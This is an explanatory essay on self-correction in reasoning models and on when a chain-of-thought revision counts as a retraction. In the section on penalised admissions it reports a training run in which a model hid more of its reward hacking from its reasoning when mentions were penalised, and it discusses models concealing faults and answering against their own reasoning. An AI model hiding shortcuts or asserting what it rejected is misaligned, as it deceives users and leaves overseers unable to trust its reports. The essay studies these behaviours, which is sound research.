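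If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the tags properly, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If a right attempt contains "wait", training reinforces that word too, whether or not it helped.

Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions became longer, and at one stage its use of "wait" increased suddenly. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as evidence that a model can develop such strategies by itself, given the right incentives.

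*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) questioned how much of this self-reflection was new. When given 500 MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". Self-reflection became more frequent after reinforcement learning, but more of it didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many openly available models. They found 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens. One of these models went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low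 partly because of the prompt format. Related openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take the word's place.

Thirteen of 14 models began using the word "wait" when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning text. In Olmo 3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, "wait" was almost absent after the initial training on general text. Its frequency rose to 4 uses per 1,000 tokens in an intermediate stage that included reasoning text, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 12.7.

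Reinforcement learning usually amplifies a habit that was already in the training data, but not always. One version of the method left the frequency of "wait" in Olmo 3's base model roughly unchanged, and in another experiment reinforcement learning removed the word after fine-tuning had introduced it. These findings weaken the claim that the model discovered self-doubt on its own, but they leave open whether reinforcement learning taught it *when* to doubt itself.

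### Habits that let reinforcement learning work

If models inherit the habit of correcting themselves, it matters which ones have it to begin with. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama.

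Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in text generated by Qwen and Llama: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen during that training. It did about as well when the examples showed the habits but reached wrong answers.

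The result with wrong answers suggests that the examples helped Llama more by giving it varied behaviour for the rewards to select from than by teaching it to play Countdown better. Rewards can reinforce useful backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Kou and colleagues' 17 runs unless those models backtracked without saying "wait". Some probably did, since many started from versions of Qwen2.5. The tasks also differ. Countdown involves trying and abandoning combinations, while a model can solve many school-competition problems without backtracking. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) extended the analysis to more models, using GPT-4o to identify the behaviours, but Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges can find trends in revision opposite to those human readers see.

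### Teaching a model where to go back to

When a model writes "wait" in free text, it is often unclear which step it is taking back. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) made this explicit. Its models number each step and can add a step, finish, or backtrack to a numbered step and give a reason. When a model backtracks, software deletes everything after that step. The software can replace the deleted text with a short note about what went wrong, so that the model doesn't try the same thing again.

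One of their tasks is a small version of Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two box must contain the digits 1 to 4. The model fills one cell per step. Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind:

```
3 4 _ _
_ 1 4 3
4 3 _ 1
1 _ 3 4
```

Call this grid step 0. Suppose a model continues as follows:

- **Step 1:** it puts 2 in the bottom row, which is right.
- **Step 2:** it puts 2 in the third cell of the top row. This breaks no rule yet, but the cell should hold 1.
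- **Step 3:** it puts 2 at the start of the second row, which is the right digit for that cell.

The top row now reads 3, 4, 2 and a blank. The blank needs a 1, but its column already has one, so nobody can complete the grid. The mistake happened at step 2 and comes to light only after step 3. Beresnev and colleagues grade a backtrack by where it lands:

| The model returns to | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
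| Step 3 | Invalid | It is already there |
| Step 2 | Valid | The step is earlier, but the wrong 2 is still in the grid |
| Step 0 | Correct | The grid is sound, but the model has thrown away a good step |
| Step 1 | Perfect | This is the last grid that it can still complete |

Beresnev and colleagues produced training examples by letting a model explore possible solutions while rule-checking software marked where each attempt failed. They then trained the model to go back to the right step and continue from there, and compared it with a model fine-tuned only on error-free solutions.

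The trained model solved 82 percent of a mixed set of Sudoku puzzles, against 65 percent for the comparison model. In a maze-like task where the model sees only the exits from its current position, the figures were 76.5 and 3.8 percent, and nearly half of the trained model's backtracks were perfect. However, the model gets a signal in the maze when it reaches a dead end, so it is responding to outside evidence and only has to work out where to return, whereas in Sudoku it has to find the contradiction in the grid.

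The third task, Blocksworld, is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The original model backtracked about 114 times per problem and solved none. Training on failures raised the success rate to 50 percent, compared with 29 percent for the model trained on flawless solutions. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 13 points, but its detailed results show 21.) Yet backtracking contributed to just over 11 percent of the solutions to problems that only the model trained on failures solved. Most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing better steps in the first place, much as Kang and colleagues found that training on text with more reflections mainly improved first answers.

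Additional training on failures usually made the Sudoku models better at backtracking but worse at solving puzzles. Returning to the right place is evidently a separate skill from choosing the next move. In all three tasks, software can check every move exactly. Nobody has an equivalent for a legal summary, where it may be unclear which sentence was the last correct one.

### Whether training improves error detection

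A trained model that writes "wait" more often may be noticing more errors or just interrupting itself more. Kou and colleagues separate the two with a test from the psychology of perception. They give a model the start of a solution, either sound or with one arithmetic error inserted, and record whether it writes "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. The hit rate is how often it does so after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so after sound work. From these they calculate:

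- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- caution: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose training raises a model's hit rate from 30 to 60 percent and its false-alarm rate from 10 to 20 percent. Sensitivity rises from 0.76 to 1.09, so the model is better at telling errors from sound work. Caution falls from 0.90 to 0.29, so the model also reports errors more readily, whether or not there are any.

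Those numbers are invented, but Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning both somewhat improved Olmo 3's ability to detect errors and lowered its threshold for correcting itself. They used planted errors, though, as Tsui did.

The other training results are similarly mixed. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning taught models to reject many more of their wrong answers, but also more of their right ones. After SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed about 14.5 percent of its wrong mathematics answers to right ones and 2.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. The model clearly distinguished between right and wrong answers, though mostly by leaving the right ones unchanged. Plausibly, training improves error detection where the reward depends on it, and the wording of retractions generalizes more easily than the ability to detect errors.

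### Penalised and requested admissions

Training can also lead a model to admit to shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) could affect the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent.

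The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

This finding bears only indirectly on trained admissions of error. It shows that a model can admit faults less often without behaving any better, so developers can't treat fewer statements of "I made a mistake" as evidence of fewer mistakes. Rewarding admissions could likewise produce more of them without improving error detection, though Google didn't test that. The two kinds of fault also differ, because a model that describes a shortcut has some representation of what it is doing, while a model that lists 27 as a prime may have no representation of its error. The finding applies best to errors that a model has already registered and could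 either mention or leave out.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes an attempt to remove a model's incentive to leave out its faults. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it. OpenAI found that a version of GPT-5 often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

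The model makes these admissions when asked, in an output reserved for the purpose, so they aren't self-initiated. They are closer to the prompted checks in earlier experiments, except that the model only has to report a fault, not repair it. A model could learn to confess reliably and still wrongly tell a user that there are five primes between 20 and 40. The user wouldn't see a correction unless somebody asked for the report and passed it on.

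## Whether a revision in a chain of thought is a retraction or a draft

Suppose a model's chain of thought contains "five. Wait, 27 is 3 times 9, so it's four", and the model then answers "four". The model may have revised a draft, like a writer crossing out a word, or it may have retracted an assertion. It may have given up a judgment, as people do when they catch a mistake while thinking silently. Or the words may be working notes in a calculation, and readers would be wrong to treat them as thoughts.

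Whether a revision is a retraction or a change to a draft affects what the model owes its users. A speaker who takes back a claim has to tell the people who heard it, while a writer can change a draft without explanation. Researchers who study language models have argued directly that reasoning text is working notes. The arguments for the other descriptions mostly apply theories that philosophers and linguists developed for people, so their strength depends on how closely models resemble people in the relevant ways.

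### A draft that nobody sees

Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, hidden reasoning guides the model's behaviour, and users and developers see at most a summary of it. OpenAI treats a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which identifies its source, and some have a recipient, such as a program the model is calling. Users typically see only the messages meant for them.

Caponetto claims that nobody can retract in private. By that principle, the model's "wait" only changed a draft. The model had told nobody "five", so nobody was entitled to ask it for the list of primes or to repeat the number on its authority, and it had no commitment to withdraw. This conclusion is an inference, since Caponetto writes about people and the facts about the model come from OpenAI.

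OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the versions before and after the October 2026 reorganisation to be similar in philosophy and practice. The argument depends only on users not seeing the text, not on the exact wording of the definition.

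The way developers train models also supports calling the reasoning a draft. Levy and colleagues point out that training shapes the final answer into something people can read as a solution, while the reasoning only has to help produce that answer. Williams and Bayne suggest that fine-tuning may give a chatbot's output the function of being true or informative. If so, the answer is more likely to have that function than the reasoning is.

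A shopper who writes "eggs" on a list and then crosses it out has changed a plan without retracting anything, because nobody else could have held the shopper to it. Someone might argue that a model is its own audience, since its later text depends on "five" much as a hearer depends on a speaker, but the shopper depends on the list too.

### Reasoning that other people read

Calling the reasoning a draft is less convincing when other people can read it. DeepSeek-R1 makes its full chain of thought available, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text often runs to pages even for simple problems. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it either alone or with the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Both the reasoning and the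 summaries made participants trust the answer more, whether or not it was right, so they became more likely to accept wrong answers.

People therefore rely on answers partly because of the reasoning shown beside them. But the experiment measured trust in the final answer, and the case for retraction depends on whether someone relied on a claim in the reasoning that the model later dropped.

Even reliance on "five" would not be enough by itself. If a man copies "five" from a colleague's scrap paper and she then crosses it out, she owes him nothing, because she never offered it to him. The case is stronger if someone invites readers to rely on the text. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, developers have presented visible reasoning as a feature that makes models more transparent. A user who believes this has some grounds for complaint if the text is misleading, though the complaint seems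 to be mainly against the developer, who decided to show users text that the model would have written anyway.

### Repair in conversation

People often revise what they are saying without anyone calling it a retraction. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks studied recordings of ordinary talk and found that speakers usually fix a problem in the same turn or in the brief gap before anyone else speaks. Listeners who notice a problem tend to wait a moment, which gives the speaker the first chance to fix it. The researchers preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because speakers also repair things that aren't mistakes, as when they search for a name.

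The psychologist Willem Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech*, analysed 959 repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. A typical repair has speech that needs fixing, then an interruption, often with a word such as "uh" or "no", and then the replacement. In "five, wait, four", "wait" is part of the interruption. Levelt also included covert repairs, in which the speaker hesitates or repeats a word without making an audible mistake. To explain these, he proposed that speakers monitor their inner speech as well as what they say aloud.

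Neither study was about assertion, but both help to show where repair ends and retraction begins. Consider three things a person might say:

- "There are fi– four primes." The speaker never finished the first claim, so this is a repair and takes back no assertion.
- "There are four numbers, I mean four primes." The speaker has made the claim more precise and still stands by the total.
- "There are five primes. Wait, four." The first sentence was a complete claim that the listener could have written down. The speaker has repaired the turn and, on a commitment account, also retracted the claim.

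"Repair" describes how and where speakers fix a problem in their talk, and "retraction" describes what happens to a commitment, so the same words can be both a repair and a retraction. The third example is open to dispute, because listeners routinely give speakers a moment to fix what they have said. One could argue that "five" doesn't bind the speaker until that moment has passed, since a listener who immediately protested "but you said five!" would seem unreasonable. But the speaker can hardly deny having said "five", and a listener who was already writing it down needed the correction.

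A "wait" in hidden reasoning looks like a spoken repair, but it has no listener. The closest human case is a covert repair, in which a speaker corrects an error before saying it and the listener notices only a pause. Similarly, a user of a chatbot that hides its reasoning sees only a delay before the answer.

### Giving up a silent judgment

Calling the change an edit to a draft can make it sound trivial. A person who counts five primes in their head, is sure of the count, and then notices that one of them, 27, isn't prime has discovered a mistake, which is different from trying one word and then preferring another.

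Munroe (2023), in *Thinking through talking to yourself*, offers a way to describe the difference. On this account, a sentence in inner speech works as a judgment when the thinker feels certain enough of it to pass their own threshold for accepting it. It then has a judgment's effects, such as ending the inquiry or leading the person to say the sentence aloud. Inner speech can also express suppositions, so "five" might be a judgment in one person's thinking and a trial answer in another's, depending on how certain each feels.

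Munroe's theory is about people, and researchers can currently test only part of it on models. They can test whether "five" plays the role of a judgment by forcing the model to answer just before "Wait". If it confidently answers "five", it had a settled answer that would have led to an assertion. Scalena and colleagues found intermediate answers of this kind in many chains. A model that writes "suppose it's five" but would not answer "five" if stopped has only tried the number out.

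It is harder to establish that a model meets Munroe's condition of felt certainty, which is about how a thought seems to the thinker. Such experiments measure confidence as the probability of certain words, and they don't show that a model experiences anything. Judgments are also supposed to end inquiry, while reasoning models often keep checking after they reach an answer. If the model was always going to check 27, "five" looks more like a candidate than a judgment. But people also reopen questions they have settled, so continued checking doesn't rule out a judgment.

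If the model's "five" functioned as a judgment, dropping it was a real revision but not a retraction, because a judgment can change without involving anyone else. A person who silently gives up "five" has changed their mind, but they have nothing to retract because they never told anyone "five".

### Working notes

Kambhampati and colleagues think that readers shouldn't treat such passages as thoughts. They argue that "aha" may signal a sudden change inside a person who says it, but when a model writes it, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the model's input. Words such as "hmm" and "wait a minute" may appear because the model is imitating the people whose text it learned from.

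Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so software could check whether the steps a model wrote led to its path. Valid steps and correct paths were only loosely correlated, especially on mazes unlike those in training. The researchers then trained models on steps swapped from different mazes. These models did as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that the models needed a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one.

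Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for question answering. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers paired with either correct or incorrect intermediate steps, and the models trained on incorrect steps answered more accurately.

These experiments show that intermediate text can improve an answer even when it doesn't mean what it appears to mean. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary correction such as "wait, 27 is 3 times 9", because the researchers deliberately trained the models on irrelevant or incorrect text. Interventions on ordinary reasoning models have found many steps whose content does affect the answer. The argument about "aha" is also incomplete, because the model's internal activity can change before it writes such a word, as Ward and colleagues found for "wait", and a single new token can change much of the computation that follows. Kambhampati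 and colleagues accept that reasoning text can have a meaning readers would recognise, but they argue that it needn't, so users shouldn't judge an answer by it.

Levy and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. They treat reasoning tokens as state, the stored information that a process needs to continue. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, in which each number is calculated from the ones before. To reach 42, the program first stores 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs these numbers, but they don't explain how it got to 42. Another program could add ten to every value before storing it and subtract ten before using it. It would store 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and still output 42, but anyone who read the stored values literally would misunderstand all of them.

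On this view, replacing "five" with "four" is like a program updating a stored value, which isn't a retraction. But a program can overwrite the old value, whereas an ordinary language model can only add text that leads its later steps to disregard it. Something in that text must therefore cancel the old value, even if it isn't the part a human reader would pick out.

However, Levy and colleagues also hypothesize that learning from enormous amounts of human writing may incline models to reason in keeping with the ordinary meanings of words, since a private code would go against that training or take extra computation. If they are right, "27 is 3 times 9" probably affects the model's later steps in roughly the way its meaning would suggest.

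Working notes can also express a judgment. People doing long division write the digits down because they can't hold them all in mind, but they also take those digits to be correct. Whether the same is true of a model's "five" depends on how the model uses it. Even a complete account of the model's private code wouldn't settle what it has told its users. If commitment is a social status, an answer addressed to a user has the meaning that speakers of the language give it, whatever role the same tokens play inside the model.

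### The primes in five settings

The table applies Caponetto's conditions for retraction to the same correction in five settings. She developed these conditions for people, and the verdicts also depend on Williams and Bayne's view that chatbots can, at least in part, assert things.

| Setting | Who received "five" | Does "wait, it's four" retract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Nobody, or the developer's monitoring software | No, it changes a draft |
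| Displayed reasoning | A user watching the model work | Usually not |
| Displayed summary | A user reading a description of the reasoning | Only if the summary asserted "five" and later withdraws it |
| An agent that acted on "five" | Whoever received its message | Not until the recipient gets a correction |
| Streamed answer | The user | Yes, if the first claim was complete |

The main objection to treating revisions in hidden reasoning as drafts is that developers do use the text, and might stop a task because of what monitoring software finds in it. But this is like reading someone's notebook, which gives the reader evidence about the writer even though the writer hasn't vouched for the contents. The revisions would count as retractions if a developer told the model to use its reasoning to report its conclusions to the people running the monitor, because the model would then be addressing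 them.

Displayed reasoning is closer to a lecturer muttering "five, no, four" at a blackboard. The students can see that she is still working, so she hasn't told them there are five. The comparison assumes that users know the work is unfinished, and some may not, since the reasoning can contain complete and confident sentences. Labels can help users tell the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss models divide their output into analysis, commentary and a final answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues say a user can typically follow the commentary. A "five" in the commentary would be nearer to an assertion than one in the analysis.

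A summary that says "The model counted five and then excluded 27" accurately describes the reasoning and needs no retraction. But if the product shows a running summary, the line "There are five primes" could appear before the reasoning reaches 27. The user would then have read a false claim. Because the user can't see the reasoning exclude 27, only a later line in the summary or the answer can retract that claim.

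Kambhampati and colleagues also treat summaries separately from raw reasoning. They compare summaries to the explanations people give after the fact to teach or convince a listener. That purpose makes a summary more like an assertion than the reasoning it condenses. But one model may have written the summary and another the reasoning, as with Claude, and a retraction has to come from the original speaker or from someone who speaks for the same organisation. If neither model speaks for the company, the user learns from the correction that the first claim was wrong, but the correction isn't strictly a retraction. A user could fairly object that they are dealing with one product, however many models it contains, which is a good reason to treat the company as the speaker of both the reasoning and the summary.

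Suppose an agent, a model that can act through other software, is helping a pupil with homework. It wrongly counts 27 among five primes, sends that total to the teacher and only then corrects the mistake in its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues describe tool calls like this one as "commitments" to the outside environment and warn that some can't be reversed. They use the word more broadly than philosophers do. An agent that deletes the wrong file has made no claim to retract, though it should restore the file or report the loss. The message to the teacher did make a claim. The agent can't unsend the message, but it can withdraw the claim by sending a second one.

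The agent has reason to correct the claim even though the pupil made it and the agent only delivered it. A representative can often correct a statement on behalf of the person they represent, and here the agent may be the only one that has noticed the mistake. If it has no permission to write to the teacher again, it should at least tell the pupil. Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, models were already supposed to give a clear account of the side effects of their actions, particularly those that the request didn't clearly imply. In the October 2026 revision, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. OpenAI also told models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

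In a streamed answer, the user sees "There are five primes" and then "Wait, 27 is 3 times 9, so there are four". This case meets the conditions best, since the claim was complete, the user received it, and the correction arrived in the same place. One objection, drawn from research on repair, is that the model may not yet have committed to the claim because it hadn't finished its turn. This is more persuasive when the correction follows within a few words than when it comes three paragraphs later, after the user has had time to act. The user may also stop reading before the correction, and the model cannot detect this, whereas a speaker might notice a listener walking away.

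### What the final answer should disclose

A model that drops 27 from its count of primes in hidden reasoning and answers "four" doesn't normally have to mention that it first had five. OpenAI's 2025 specification classes deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if that information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The earlier total wouldn't change the user's understanding of how many primes there are.

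OpenAI's examples fit this reading. For a difficult AIME problem, OpenAI accepts a correct solution with no history of failed attempts. It finds minor issues with a reply that goes through two failed approaches and apologises for not solving the problem, and with one that gives a doubtful result and names the shaky assumption behind it. A confident wrong solution breaks the guidelines. These examples come from the 2025 text, and OpenAI may have removed some of them in August 2026 along with its guidance for older models.

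One objection to this verdict is that a model's history is evidence of its reliability. If the model switched six times between four and five before settling on four, a user with something at stake would want to know. OpenAI's rule of thumb was that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. That rule applies to the doubt that remains at the end. "I think it's four, but check whether I've missed one" is more useful than a list of abandoned totals. If the model found a clear error and fixed it, there may be no doubt left to report. Describing the revision could also mislead the user, since participants in the experiment on displayed reasoning trusted wrong answers more when they saw how the model had arrived at them.

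An abandoned conclusion does need a mention when it has already reached someone or had an effect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the honesty section of the October revision as a requirement to be truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Sending the teacher the wrong total is something the agent did, so it has to tell the pupil about that as well as give the right total.

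Contradicting an earlier turn without saying so is worse than leaving out a draft, because the user received the earlier claim as an answer. Suppose the model told the user yesterday that there are five primes in a range, and today, while helping with a related problem, it writes "since there are four primes in that range". The user may not notice the change. If they do, they have two answers and can't tell which one the model stands by. A model that has dropped the first claim and can see that the user still relies on it fails Icard and colleagues' proposed test of persistent honesty. If the omission is deliberate, the model may also be withholding something that would change the user's understanding of the truth.

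Someone who rejects persistent honesty could object to this verdict, saying that honesty requires only a true statement today and that the user can compare the answers as easily as the model can. This is hard to accept when the user has no reason to look back, as with the client who was told 30 days to appeal. Another difficulty is that yesterday's answer may have dropped out of the model's input, and a model can't knowingly leave an earlier claim standing if it has no record of making it. The user is still misled, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT users may not know which parts of a long conversation the model still has access to. Only the developer can fix this, for example by showing users which parts have dropped out.

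The most serious case is when a model changes "five" to "four" in its chain of thought and then answers "five". If the reasoning shows what the model believed, the model has asserted something it had just rejected, which breaks even the simpler rule against asserting what one doesn't believe. This holds whether or not the "wait" in its reasoning counts as a retraction.

The weak point is the assumption that the reasoning shows what the model believed. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes write a correct check and then give an answer that doesn't reflect it, and in the maze experiments a model's written steps were a poor guide to its path. Such a model could write "four" in its reasoning and "five" in its answer because of a computational error, and the answer would then be false but not a lie. Forced answering, probes and patterns across many conversations could help to tell a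 slip from a lie. Random slips should go in every direction, so answers that depart from the reasoning mainly when the truth is unwelcome suggest something other than chance.

A model's reasoning and reply can also differ simply because of its instructions. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying was a default that developers and users could explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect if users ask whether it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as the right reply. Fred might have the correct answer in its reasoning but leave it out of the reply. The reply still misleads the user, but much of the responsibility lies with the developer who asked for it.
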